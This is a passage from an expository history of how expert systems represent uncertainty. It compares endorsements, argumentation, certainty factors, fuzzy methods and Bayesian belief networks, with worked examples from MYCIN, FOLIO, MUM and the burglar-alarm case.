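These rules allow three extensions. In the first, the client doesn't tolerate risk, so the rules about shares don't apply. In the other two she does, and she should buy the shares in one but not in the other. Doyle made the probability of each extension proportional to 2 to the power of minus its size, so each additional member halves the probability. The size includes the four rules themselves.

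| Extension | Size | Weight | Probability | Probability if all extensions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, not-c1 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Rules, c1, c2 | 6 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rules, c1, not-c2 | 6 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The degree of belief in a statement is the total probability of the extensions that contain it. This is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for c1 and 1/4 for c2.

These numbers depend on the weighting that Doyle chose. If all three extensions counted equally, the belief in c1 would be 2/3 and the belief in c2 would be 1/3, although the rules are the same. In this example, his weighting looks natural because it matches a program that tosses a fair coin to decide on c1 and, if it accepts c1, tosses again to decide on c2. The weighting no longer matches such a program when a conclusion follows without any choice. Suppose a fifth rule adds that a client who tolerates risk can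 always wait out a fall in the market. Both extensions with c1 gain a member, and the belief in c1 drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although spelling out what follows from a statement should not make it less credible.

The expert's experience of clients doesn't enter the calculation either. The 1/2 for c1 comes from a pair of opposed rules, and it would be 1/2 whether a tenth or nine-tenths of her clients tolerated risk. A program that printed it would be giving a figure that no expert had given, the same fault that critics found in MYCIN's 0.48. Doyle's purpose was more theoretical. He wanted to show that numbers can be derived from reasons, and he thought the reverse unlikely, so reasons might be the more basic form of knowledge. He acknowledged that existing programs for handling such rules could not compute degrees of belief, and that finding a practical way to do so would take considerable theoretical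 work.

### Uncertainty without exceptions to list

Doyle conceded that not every probability breaks down into cases. Some come from physical measurements, and some from an expert's experience of how often a rule works or how reliable a kind of data is. If a laboratory test misses 5% of infections and nobody knows why, its users have a good number but no list of exceptions. Even where exceptions could be found, finding them might take too much work.

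He considered having a program assume the more likely outcome and correct the assumption if it turned out to be wrong. That would be bad for a patient with a 10% chance of meningitis, because the program would assume that she didn't have it. He also suggested letting measured probabilities influence which extension a program chooses, but nobody had worked out how to do this. He recommended using probabilities "only as a tool of last resort".

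Bonissone and Decker objected that symbolic methods can handle incomplete information but not imprecise information. If a blood culture has not come back, a program can assume the usual result and withdraw the assumption later. But a doctor who judges an infection "fairly likely" is reporting a degree of likelihood, and may not be waiting for any missing fact. A rule that either applies or doesn't cannot store that degree. Exceptions are therefore most useful when the expert's doubt comes from special cases she can learn to recognise.

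### Reasons with names

Numbers can also hide what kind of evidence an expert has. Cohen and Grinberg, in *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a man who was convicted on the word of eyewitnesses. The testimony outweighed his alibi until the police caught a second man who looked very like him, and then the alibi outweighed the testimony. Eyewitness evidence relies on the assumption that people look different from one another. A program that had stored only a strength of, say, 0.9 for the testimony would have had no record of this assumption, and so no way to tell that the second arrest undermined it. (A probability model can produce the same reversal, but only if its builder has thought to include the possibility of a lookalike.)

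Cohen and Grinberg's alternative is the endorsement, a label that records a reason to believe or disbelieve a conclusion, such as "direct evidence", "assumption", "corroboration" or "contradiction". They compare the process to a proposal moving through a bureaucracy, where the city council won't look at a plan until the planning department and the lawyers have approved it. In the program, small rules check the reasoning and attach a label to each conclusion that meets their requirements. One rule might attach its label to a figure only if the program calculated it by plain arithmetic from other figures that introduced no doubt.

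Doyle's earlier program, from 1979, stored the support for each conclusion but treated all support alike. Endorsements have ranks. In most situations direct evidence is better than indirect, inference is better than assumption, and an eyewitness account is better than circumstantial evidence. The certainty of a conclusion is the rank of its strongest endorsement. Ranking endorsements takes a lot of knowledge about the world. Cohen and Grinberg give the example of whether a drunken eyewitness's word is better than a dozen respectable but circumstantial stories, a question they leave open.

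The program also has to determine which endorsements of a rule's conditions pass to its conclusion. Normally all of them do, but there are exceptions. If a program averages several figures and one is suspiciously high, the label "extreme" applies to that figure but usually not to the average. If two reports agree and only one comes from an inaccurate source, the conclusion need not be labeled "inaccurate". If both sources are inaccurate, the conclusion should carry a warning that their errors may compound.

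### Two figures for one income

Cohen and Grinberg developed the theory using FOLIO, a program that interviewed investors and recommended how to divide their money. FOLIO needs a figure for the client's interest income before tax. It estimates $35,000 from the client's description of his investments and an assumed interest rate, but the client reports $40,000. A program with endorsements can handle this conflict in several ways.

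- It can judge that the gap doesn't matter for the present purpose, and take either figure or the average. The result carries a label such as "arbitrary", which ranks low.
- It can prefer the figure with the better endorsements. The program's estimate depends on an assumption, and today's interest rates are a poor guide to what the client earned. The client's own report is direct evidence, so the program chooses $40,000.
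- It can carry both figures forward and hope that a later step will settle the matter. This soon becomes expensive, since ten unresolved pairs would make 1,024 combinations.
- It can return to an earlier conflict when the purpose changes, and settle it differently.

In the worked example, the program first uses the client's figure of $40,000 for his interest. It then calculates his total income, which also includes a salary of $40,000 and some smaller amounts. The $5,000 gap between the client's figure and the program's own estimate was a seventh of that estimate, but it is only between 5% and 6% of the total. An error in one of several independent parts matters less to their sum, so the program returns to the conflict and uses the average, $37,500. It then calculates a tax bracket of 50%, while the client says 45%. Investment advice only requires knowing that the bracket is "high", so the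 program replaces the exact figure with this broader conclusion, which is safe to rely on. Five percentage points would matter to the tax authorities, so the conclusion carries a label recording how the program reached it, for use in later steps.

Cohen and Grinberg conclude that it makes little sense to call something certain except in relation to a task. MYCIN used its cut-off of 0.2 for every purpose. Their point is good, but it doesn't require giving up numbers. A doctor can require a probability of 0.9 before operating and 0.3 before prescribing a harmless course of tablets. FOLIO's method works better when nobody knows whether the client's figure should be rated 0.6 or 0.7 but everybody can see why it deserves more trust than the program's.

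Judging whether a figure is good enough is not easy either. Cohen and Grinberg write that a gap of $5,000 between two figures would probably not matter in estimating whether the client has more income than he needs. Two pages later they write that the average of the two figures might not be certain enough to decide whether a portfolio produces too much interest, which is nearly the same question. Experts who label reasons can be as inconsistent as experts who give numbers, and a program cannot use arithmetic to detect the inconsistency.

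### SOLOMON and HMMM

Cohen built part of the theory into a program called SOLOMON, which worked with FOLIO's investment rules. He reported in his dissertation on the program, *Heuristic reasoning about uncertainty*, that numerical degrees of belief "have not proved necessary". Like MYCIN, SOLOMON reasoned backward from a question, but instead of using a fixed cut-off, it checked whether a conclusion had the right combination of endorsements for each goal. A used-car salesman's word might be good enough to establish who won last night's football game, but not the condition of a car.

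SOLOMON also treated bad endorsements as problems to solve. If none of its rules produced an answer, it could look for a condition the expert had labelled "maybe too restrictive", drop it, and try the rule again. It then attached a note to the answer that it had relaxed the rule. It never dropped a condition the expert had labelled essential.

Combining the labels was harder. Cohen, David and colleagues call SOLOMON's method "doubly flawed" in *Theory of Endorsement and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), a report on work at the University of Massachusetts. Every conclusion inherited all the labels of its conditions, even though a reason to doubt a condition is not always a reason to doubt the conclusion. The labels also piled up. If each fact starts with two labels, each rule has two conditions, and each conclusion adds two labels of its own, a conclusion three rules deep carries 30, and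 a user would find it hard to learn much from so many.

Their next program, HMMM, tried to infer which plan a person was following from the steps they took. Suppose one plan consists of steps a, b and c, and another of steps b, d and e. If the user does a and then b, he is most likely following the first plan. HMMM records in favour of this interpretation that b continues a plan already under way, and against it that either step could be a mistake and that b also begins the second plan. A special rule then removes the objection that a could be a mistake, because b fitted the same plan. If the user then does d, which occurs only in the second plan, that plan gains support and a begins to look like a mistake.

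The rule removes the suspicion completely, although a second matching step should only weaken it. To represent stronger and weaker reasons, the group attached numerical weights to the endorsements and raised a weight when one reason supported another. HMMM could also sort its readings into likely, neutral and unlikely without using the weights. Still, the group was using numbers again within a few years of the claim that they were unnecessary, and it had the same difficulty saying what they meant.

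Cohen and colleagues write that the harder question of where endorsements come from and what they mean eventually held up the work. A label such as "could be a mistake" looks meaningful to a person, but a program can use it only through rules for attaching, ranking and combining it, and someone has to write those rules for every field. The group worried that a complex field would need dozens of labels and many ways of combining them. Numbers avoid this work because one formula combines them all, but that formula relies on hidden assumptions.

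### Testing a ranking of reasons

The Massachusetts group then built GRANT, which matched research proposals to organisations that might pay for them. It is one of the few such programs whose reasons somebody checked in detail against an expert's judgement. GRANT had a network of more than 4,500 research topics, joined by 48 types of link, and the interests of 700 funding agencies. The group wrote about 120 judgements on which chains of links were promising, and sorted them into classes that included "very likely", "likely" and "maybe". For example, an agency that supports research on plants will probably consider a study of dandelions, because a dandelion is a kind of plant, but one that supports research on heart disease will probably not pay for a general study of anatomy.

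They tested GRANT on 27 proposals that represented the interests of new staff at the university. A wide search of the network turned up 2,145 matches between a proposal and an agency, and an expert on funding judged 132 of them worth pursuing. A keyword search made 164 suggestions, including 58 of the good matches. GRANT made 295, including 88 of the good matches. GRANT therefore found about 50% more good matches than the keyword search, but a slightly larger share of its suggestions were bad.

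The group also checked what share of each class's suggestions were good matches. Of the suggestions from "very likely" chains, 45% were good, compared with 21% of those added by "likely" chains and 35% of those added by "maybe" chains. The group planned to revise the "likely" chains because they had done worse than the "maybe" ones. Leaving out the numbers had not kept the group from misjudging their reasons, so a ranking of reasons needs checking against outcomes just as a probability does.

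### MUM and the choice of what to do next

MUM, a medical program from the same group, dealt with chest and abdominal pain. It represented belief with seven levels: disconfirmed, strongly detracted, detracted, unknown, supported, strongly supported and confirmed. These levels resemble a term set, but MUM had no general formula for combining them. Instead, the expert stated what followed from each group of findings. For example, she might say that a certain pattern of pain in a heavy smoker makes one disease "strongly supported" and another only "supported".

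MUM avoided the hidden assumptions of T-norms because the expert could take account of how her findings were related. Two findings with seven levels each have 49 combinations, and three have 343, but the expert described only the ones that mattered to her. Cohen and colleagues had expected the questioning to be a burden, but they report that they found it easy, and that it was much easier to explain than a general numerical method. They did not measure whether experts would give the same answers if asked again.

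MUM was designed mainly to ask the right questions in the right order. Angina and spasm of the oesophagus can cause identical pain, and a doctor tries to rule out angina first because it is more dangerous, even if it is less probable. MUM's rules put cheap, weak evidence before expensive, strong evidence. It would start with a stress test and request an angiogram, which is costly, risky and painful, only if the stress test supported the suspicion of angina.

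Cohen, in *The control of reasoning under uncertainty*, developed this into a general view that a program should never take an action that cannot change its belief in any hypothesis, and that a good strategy should work however the program combines its evidence. He doubted that full decision analysis could choose the actions, because it needs the probability of every outcome of every sequence of steps. But although he had earlier worked on replacing degrees of belief, his strategies use them to choose actions, taking into account, among other things, the current degree of belief in a hypothesis and the degree that a test might bring it to.

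An expert system can also store a probability, such as 0.7, together with the reason for it. Wellman and Heckerman (2013), in *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning*, argue that no single method should have to make the decision and also do all the tasks around it. They propose that a program calculate with probabilities while a separate part of it reasons about the probability statements. They think this weakens the case against Bayesian methods, since many of the objections concern tasks that probability theory was never suited to do alone.

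### Comparing reasons class by class

Endorsements were also used in teaching. Murray's *An Endorsement-based Approach to Student Modeling for Planner-controlled Tutors* describes a program that taught people to find faults in a complicated machine. An earlier version kept a number for how well the student knew each topic and changed the lesson plan when a number crossed a threshold. It missed needed changes with cautious settings and made unwarranted ones with bolder settings.

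Murray replaced the numbers with a list of reasons ranked by reliability. A consistent trend in a student's answers ranks highest, followed by the student's admission that he doesn't understand something, then a claim that he does, and then single test answers. Among test answers, short written answers rank above multiple choice, and multiple choice above true or false. To decide whether the student understands a topic, the program pairs off the reasons for and against in the highest class. If any are left over on one side, that side wins. If they balance, the program moves down to the next class.

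This procedure needs only an order of reliability among reasons, but no number of weaker reasons can outweigh a stronger one. By itself, it would let a student's claim to understand valves override ten wrong answers. Murray avoids this by treating a run of similar answers as a new reason, a trend, which ranks above the claim. In his example, a student says he understands a type of valve but then answers two of three questions about it wrongly, and the program no longer accepts his claim. The builder has to foresee every case in which small pieces of evidence should add up, whereas a method that adds up numbers covers these cases automatically. Murray illustrates his method with this scenario but reports no trial with students.

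### Arguments for and against

John Fox, of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, went furthest in using recorded reasons in practical medicine. He had studied human decision-making in the laboratory and thought that a qualitative description fitted it at least as well as a numerical one. He compared two programs on the records of some 400 patients who had one of five stomach or bowel conditions. One used a simple form of Bayes' theorem. The other used rules without numbers, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer", and counted the arguments for and against each condition. Both were right about 70% of the time, but the one with rules needed only half as much information about symptoms.

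Fox and Krause (2013) build a general method on this idea in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, a paper first given in 1991. They argue that where there are few statistics, using numbers to make fine distinctions between options can produce "illusory precision". In their method, an argument has a claim, its grounds (the facts and theories that connect the evidence to the claim) and a qualifier. In the simplest version, the qualifier shows whether the argument confirms, supports, opposes or eliminates the claim. The program then sorts the claims into classes.

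| Class | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Conceivable | No argument eliminates the claim |
| Possible | The claim is conceivable, and at least one argument supports it |
| Plausible | The claim is possible, and no argument opposes it |
| Confirmed | The claim is conceivable, and at least one argument confirms it |

The Oxford System of Medicine, a program for general practitioners, used this scheme. A doctor can easily see why a diagnosis is only "possible" by reading the argument against it. But the classes don't reflect how good the arguments are. A diagnosis with ten strong arguments for it and one feeble one against it is "possible", while a diagnosis with a single feeble argument for it is "plausible". Fox and Krause accept that the scheme is coarse, and allow system builders to add finer qualifiers, including probabilities where they have the data.

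One cited study shows a limit of working without numbers. A purely symbolic program behaved differently from a probabilistic one only when the correct diagnosis was uncommon, with a prior probability of 0.03 or less. A list of arguments for a rare disease can look the same as a list for a common one unless someone adds the disease's rarity as an argument.

Fox's *The CREDO stack* describes how the method led to PROforma, a computer language for describing medical decisions and plans. In PROforma, each decision consists of options, ways to construct arguments about them, and rules for recommending one. Developers have used it to build programs for prescribing, assessing the genetic risk of cancer, treating leukaemia in children and planning the care of breast cancer patients. Fox reports that every trial up to then had shown measurable benefits. In the breast cancer work, the program's recommendations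 followed best practice significantly more often than the specialist team's unaided decisions did. Because these trials compared the programs with unaided clinicians, they support using explicit arguments in medicine but don't show that arguments work better than probabilities.

Fox saw arguments and numbers as compatible. In a shorter paper with the same main title, he treats a numerical scheme, such as a Bayesian one, as a special form of argument in which the qualifier is a number. An expert with good records can give a probability, and one without them can say "supports". His general principle is that confidence in a claim should grow with the number of arguments for it. As with MYCIN's rules, that holds only if the arguments don't all depend on the same doubtful theory.

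### Arguments that attack other arguments

Fox's arguments all bear directly on a claim, and the program weighs them together. In another kind of argumentation, which became its own research field in the 1990s, arguments attack one another. One argument can rebut another by supporting the opposite conclusion, or undercut it by attacking the link between its evidence and its conclusion. The arrest of the lookalike undercuts the eyewitness testimony. It removes the reason to think that the convicted man is guilty, but it doesn't prove that he is innocent.

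A program can then work out which arguments to accept. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If the lookalike turns out to have been in prison on the day of the crime, the argument about the lookalike is defeated and the eyewitness testimony is accepted again. The procedure needs no numbers, and it restores a defeated argument much as Doyle's rules restore a withdrawn conclusion.

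Recording which arguments attack which does not settle a conflict when two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them. Each can be part of a consistent position, so there are two acceptable sets of arguments, much as Doyle's conflicting defaults allow two extensions. A cautious program accepts neither argument. A program that must choose needs a judgement of which argument is stronger, and an expert has to supply it as a ranking, a word or a number.

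## The defence of probability

In the mid-1980s a small group of researchers held that probability was still the best way to express judgements about which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. Most of their colleagues in artificial intelligence thought it demanded too much data and computing for realistic problems. According to the computer scientist Simon Parsons, the group held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985 because its members felt their views were not getting a fair hearing.

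Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, dismissed certainty factors, belief functions, fuzzy logic and endorsements as unnecessary, because "probability is all that is needed". Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenged anyone to name something the alternatives could do that probability could not do better. Defenders of probability agreed that the numbers in programs like MYCIN caused trouble, but they blamed the questions that builders asked experts and the formulas that combined the answers. They also argued that builders who gave up probability still relied on its awkward assumptions but no longer had a way to state them.

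### Probability as a description of what someone knows

Cheeseman defines a probability as a degree of belief, given particular evidence. Two doctors can therefore both be right to give different probabilities of pneumonia if one has listened to the patient's chest and the other has only heard the cough. The definition also addresses the complaint about data, because a doctor can hold a belief about a rare combination of symptoms even if she has never seen it. If a probability had to be the share of earlier patients with the same symptoms who had pneumonia, nobody could give one for that combination.

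Critics had objected that a point probability usually overstates what anyone knows. Cheeseman replies that none of them had shown that this does any harm. He compares a fair die with a loaded one whose favoured number is unknown. The probability of a six on the next throw is 1/6 for both, because nothing in the evidence favours one number over another. For the loaded die, 1/6 describes present knowledge and doesn't imply that the die is fair.

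This is a good reply for a bet on the next throw. But as with the magician's coin, a program that stores only the 1/6 can't work out how much later throws should change it. Henrion (1986) also defends probability in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, but says that a single figure is often enough unless someone has to decide whether to gather more information. A medical program faces that decision whenever it considers ordering another test.

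Cheeseman gets his 1/6 by spreading probability as evenly as the evidence allows. The same method would give Walley's football fan 1/3 for each result. Its critics point out that the answer depends on how people count the possibilities. Five possibilities get 1/5 each, but if one of them covers two cases, each of the six gets 1/6. Cheeseman answers that real problems usually settle how to count. If people know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas of sea should get equal probabilities. Diseases are harder to count, since one textbook may list a single kind of hepatitis where another lists five. Cheeseman expects background knowledge to supply unequal starting probabilities in practice, so the builder still has to ask the expert for them.

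Cheeseman also thinks that Cohen and Grinberg drew the wrong conclusion from their work on endorsements. They had shown that a program should record the evidence behind each judgement, and inferred that it could do without numbers, but a program can record its evidence and still use probabilities. Cheeseman objects that a program without numbers can only report which diagnosis is the most probable. If the most probable of twenty diagnoses has a probability of 0.1, a doctor should know that before treating it. This is a good objection to a program that only ranks diagnoses, but it has less force against MUM, whose seven levels of belief could show that even the leading diagnosis had little support.

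### What certainty factors assume

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, found faults in MYCIN's method while the program was still being developed. He applied its builders' definition of a certainty factor, the share of the initial doubt that the evidence removes, to two hypotheses.

| | Probability before | Probability after | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
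| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses, so it would put the second one first, although the first is more probable.

The order can't be reversed like this if all the hypotheses start out equally probable. Henrion points out that a program that ignores starting probabilities in effect treats them as equal. He illustrates the danger with James, who tests positive for syphilis in a blood test before his wedding. The test gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people, and his doctor tells him that he has a 99% chance of having the disease. James's fiancée, a statistician, finds out that about 1 in 10,000 men of his background have it. Among 10,000 such men, the one with the disease and about 100 without it would test positive, so James's probability is about 1%.

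Adams also showed that experts cannot choose certainty factors freely. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 1/11, and one piece of evidence has a certainty factor of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8/11. A second piece of evidence is independent of the first, in the whole population and among the cases where the hypothesis is true. Together they cannot raise the probability above 1, so the second can multiply it by at most 11/8. On its own, the second could therefore raise the probability only from 1/11 to 1/8, a certainty factor of about 0.04. An expert who gives it 0.3 has contradicted herself, and MYCIN would not detect the contradiction. Adams thought that MYCIN worked anyway because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected the method to do worse in many other fields.

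In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986, reissued 2013), Heckerman found that under the original definition of certainty factors, the order of the evidence affects the resulting probability. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

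Heckerman therefore set the definition aside and started from the properties the builders wanted. For example, the order of the evidence should make no difference, and a factor of 0 should leave belief unchanged. He proved that any number with these properties must be a function of the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. On the invented ward, 8 of the 10 infected patients had a rash, as did 18 of the 90 others. The likelihood ratio of a rash is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Before anyone looks for a rash, the odds of infection are 10 to 90. Multiplying them by 4 gives 40 to 90, or a probability of 0.31, the same answer Bayes' theorem gave.

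Although MYCIN's builders didn't intend it, their formula for combining favourable evidence agrees exactly with Bayes' theorem if the certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio. In Heckerman's figures for the burglar alarm, Dr. Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm is sounding and 0.4 if it isn't, so his call has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a certainty factor of 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons calls with probability 0.4 if it is sounding and 0.04 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 10 and a factor of 0.9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 20, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, the same figure that MYCIN's formula gives.

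Heckerman also proposed another conversion from likelihood ratios to certainty factors, (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), for which the formula for combining two factors x and y is (x + y)/(1 + xy). In an experiment in *Managing Uncertainty in Rule Based Cognitive Models* (2013), people rated how certain a conclusion was when two rules supported it, and the combining formulas for the two conversions fitted their ratings equally well. But an expert's 0.5 implies a likelihood ratio of 2 under the first conversion and 3 under the second. A builder who only asks how strong the evidence is on a scale from 1 to 10 can't tell which ratio the expert means. Heckerman concluded that builders have to ask for certainty factors in a precise way. They could ask how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and how often when it is false.

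### Independence and the three urns

MYCIN's formula is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. "Idiot Bayes" makes the same assumption when there are only two possible hypotheses, but with three or more, MYCIN's assumption is much stronger because a hypothesis can then be false in several different ways.

Heckerman and Horvitz (reissued 2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, use three urns to show that a rule's certainty factor can depend on what is already known. One urn has equal numbers of white and black balls, one has only white balls, and one has only black balls. Someone holds one of them, without knowing which, and draws balls from it, putting each one back. If the first ball is black, the probability that this is the mixed urn does not change, because half the balls in the mixed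 urn are black and so are half of those in the other two together. The rule "if a black ball, then the mixed urn" should therefore have a certainty factor of 0. But if the first ball is white, this can't be the all-black urn, and a black ball on the second draw proves that it is the mixed one, so the same rule now needs a factor of 1.

"Idiot Bayes" handles the urns correctly because it only assumes that draws from any given urn are independent. MYCIN's builders wanted to avoid the assumptions of "idiot Bayes" but adopted a stricter one. A program that has to choose among many organisms nearly always faces the same problem as the person with three urns.

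### An earthquake in the burglar-alarm example

Heckerman and Horvitz trace the trouble to an idea that builders took from logic, that a rule can be added or deleted without checking the rest. This works for a rule such as "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet", because no other fact can change it. But the strength of an uncertain rule can depend on what else is true. In Clancey's rules about rain, for example, clouds were stronger evidence in summer than in winter. This dependence was easy to miss in MYCIN, because anyone could add a rule without rewriting the others.

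Mr. Holmes's alarm shows how badly this can turn out. The example comes from Kim and Pearl, who developed an early method for calculating with belief networks, and Heckerman uses an extended version. After the two calls, Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and he hears a report of one on the radio. He should now be less worried about a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. To represent the news, a builder might add two rules:

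- If the radio reports an earthquake, conclude that there was an earthquake (0.9998).
- If there was an earthquake, conclude that the alarm is sounding (0.95).

The report now also supports the alarm, and the alarm supports a burglary, so MYCIN's arithmetic raises the certainty factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

The builder could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7. But then a radio report of an earthquake would make Holmes think a burglary less likely even when nobody had called, although earthquakes do not keep burglars away. To get every case right, the builder would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news. Three observations, each present or absent, make eight combinations, and each further observation doubles the number.

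Pearl explains that the effect of a change in belief should depend on its source. If a call makes the alarm more probable, the alarm's causes become more probable too, but if a known cause makes the alarm more probable, the other causes do not. MYCIN kept only the certainty of the alarm, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

The same loss leads to double counting. In an example from Henrion, radio, television and newspapers all report that the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant killed thousands of people. Each report makes the claim more believable until it turns out that they all rely on one unconfirmed telephone interview. People easily see that the three reports are then worth little more than one, but none of the better-known methods for expert systems could make that distinction, because each assumed a fixed relationship between sources.

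Some supporters of fuzzy logic claimed that it needed no assumption about how pieces of evidence are related, but its rule of taking the lower of two certainties assumes the greatest possible overlap. Henrion compares them to a settler in Alaska who hopes to deal with the winter by adopting a language that has no word for snow. He accepts that calculating ranges, as INFERNO does, avoids assuming how the evidence is related, though it may produce a range from 0 to 1.

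### Belief networks

In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, Pearl describes belief networks, the alternative he did most to develop. A belief network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects and never form a loop. The builder gives each variable a probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. In Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each neighbour's call, and from the earthquake to the radio report.

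A missing arrow also carries information. No arrow connects burglary directly to Watson's call, which means that once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, a burglary makes no further difference to whether Watson calls. Six variables that are each true or false have 64 combinations, and a builder who assumed nothing would need 63 numbers for them. Holmes's network needs 12:

- A burglary has a probability of 0.0001 and an earthquake 0.0003.
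- The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is only a burglary, 0.2 if there is only an earthquake, 0.96 if there are both and 0.01 if there is neither.
- Watson, Gibbons and the radio need two numbers each, such as Watson's 0.8 and 0.4.

The laws of probability then determine everything else, and they get the earthquake right.

| What Holmes has learnt | MYCIN's certainty factor for a burglary | Probability of a burglary in the network |
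|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.01% |
| Both neighbours have called | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| Both have called and the radio reports an earthquake | 0.99 | 0.06% |

The calls make a burglary 16 times as probable as before, and the news takes back more than half of the increase. (The table also shows how misleading it would be to read 0.94 as a probability, since burglaries are so rare that even after two calls Holmes has probably not had one.)

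The expert also works differently, first drawing the arrows, which takes judgements about what affects what, and only then supplying numbers. Heckerman reports that people judge independence much more easily than they estimate probabilities. Experts can also give their estimates from cause to effect, the direction they find easier, and the program reverses them with Bayes' theorem. These estimates stay valid for longer. During a flu epidemic, a fever becomes weaker evidence of pneumonia, but pneumonia patients are as likely to have a fever as before. MYCIN's experts would have had to revise a rule that led from fever to pneumonia, whereas the builder of a network only has to raise the probability of flu.

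Henrion takes another example from Clancey's criticism of MYCIN. One rule concluded that a patient with a certain rash might have *Neisseria*, a bacterium that causes some types of meningitis, unless the patient had leukaemia. The rule was based on the fact that either disease can cause the rash. A program that also diagnosed leukaemia would need a second rule with the diseases swapped, and the two rules would then refer to each other in a circle. In a network, the expert states the fact once, and the program uses it to calculate the probability of each disease.

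A variable with many causes can still need too many numbers. If ten diseases can cause a fever, a full table has 1,024 entries. Henrion and colleagues describe a common shortcut, the noisy-or, which assumes that each cause works independently of the others. The expert then gives one number per disease. If one disease causes a fever in 80% of patients and another in 50%, a patient with both has no fever only if both diseases fail to cause one. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of a fever is 0.9. MYCIN's formula for combining evidence uses the same arithmetic, but the noisy-or describes how diseases act, which a doctor can check. Even with this shortcut, a network for internal medicine needed about 40,000 numbers for its links between diseases and findings, and about 4,000 more for findings that appear without any of the listed diseases.

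No known method calculates exact answers quickly for every network. In practice, the speed depends largely on the shape of the diagram. A network for nerve and muscle disorders with about 1,000 variables gave its diagnoses in under five seconds, while the network for internal medicine seemed too densely connected for exact calculation. Simpler probabilistic programs had already done well before MYCIN became famous. One program, which assumed that findings were independent and that each patient had a single disease, correctly diagnosed more than 90% of patients with acute abdominal pain, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. Henrion and colleagues attribute the decline of such programs partly to poor user interfaces.

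### Coping with imprecise numbers

Networks answer the objection that experts' numbers contradict one another, and they let experts answer easier questions. They don't make the answers exact. Henrion and colleagues accept that someone may be unable to say whether a probability is 0.7 or 0.8, and recommend trying both. If the best decision is the same, the difference doesn't matter. If it changes, the analyst can look more closely at that part of the model, for example by asking about smokers and non-smokers separately. This works well for a single decision. A program that will advise on thousands of different patients is harder to check this way, because almost any of its numbers might matter to one of them. (How often they do is a question for experiments.)

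Probability theory can also represent a vague opinion and allow data to correct it, an approach Henrion credits to Cheeseman and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The program represents both the probability and how it might change after someone consults another source of information. One way to do this is to treat an expert's opinion as if it came from a certain number of cases. Suppose a doctor says that 70% of patients with an infection have a fever, but isn't very sure, so the builder treats this as 14 patients out of 20. If hospital records then show a fever in 20 of 40 patients, the combined figure is 34 out of 60, or 0.57. If she had been sure enough for her opinion to count as 70 out of 100, the same records would have lowered it only to 0.64.

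This lets the program store the doubt that MYCIN's single number left out. The builder still has to decide whether an opinion should count as much as 20 cases or 100, which may be as hard to judge as the probability. But a mistake there matters less as records accumulate, at least for common diseases.

Michael Wellman showed in 1988 that a program can reason with a network that has no numbers. The expert marks each arrow with a plus or a minus. A plus means that the effect is at least as probable with the cause as without it, whatever else is true. A burglary makes the alarm more probable and the alarm makes Watson's call more probable, so the program can conclude that Watson's call makes a burglary more probable. Wellman also defined signs for the way two causes act together. Signs cannot settle a conflict, however. If the calls count in favour of a burglary and the earthquake counts against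 it, the program can't determine whether a burglary is more probable than it was before the first call. With numbers, the network can be used to calculate that a burglary is still about six times as probable.

### A scale with words and numbers

A group at Utrecht University had to obtain 4,000 probabilities from two experts for a network about cancer of the oesophagus, and found the usual methods unsuitable. A plain numerical scale gave the experts too little guidance. Choosing between gambles took too long, and the experts disliked gambling with their patients' health, even hypothetically.

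The group printed a vertical line from 0% to 100% next to each question, with words on one side and numbers on the other. To choose the words, Renooij and Witteman (1999, *Talking probabilities*) asked 53 people for the terms they commonly used and got 144 different expressions, 95 of which only one person mentioned. They kept common terms and asked other people to rank them and judge how much each differed from the others. The finished scale ran from "impossible" at the bottom through "improbable" (15%), "uncertain" (25%), "fifty-fifty", "expected" (75%) and "probable" (85%) to "certain" at the top. They dropped "possible" because medical students placed it at 96% and other students at 84%.

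Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, report that the two experts answered 150 to 175 questions an hour, a rate at which all 4,000 would take about 25 hours. With these rough first estimates, the network gave the correct diagnosis for 85% of patients. The experts found the method easy, and said that they thought in words more often when they felt less certain. The words were only a guide, since an expert could mark any point on the line. For example, the experts took "improbable" to mean less than 15%, so they started at that word and made their mark lower down.

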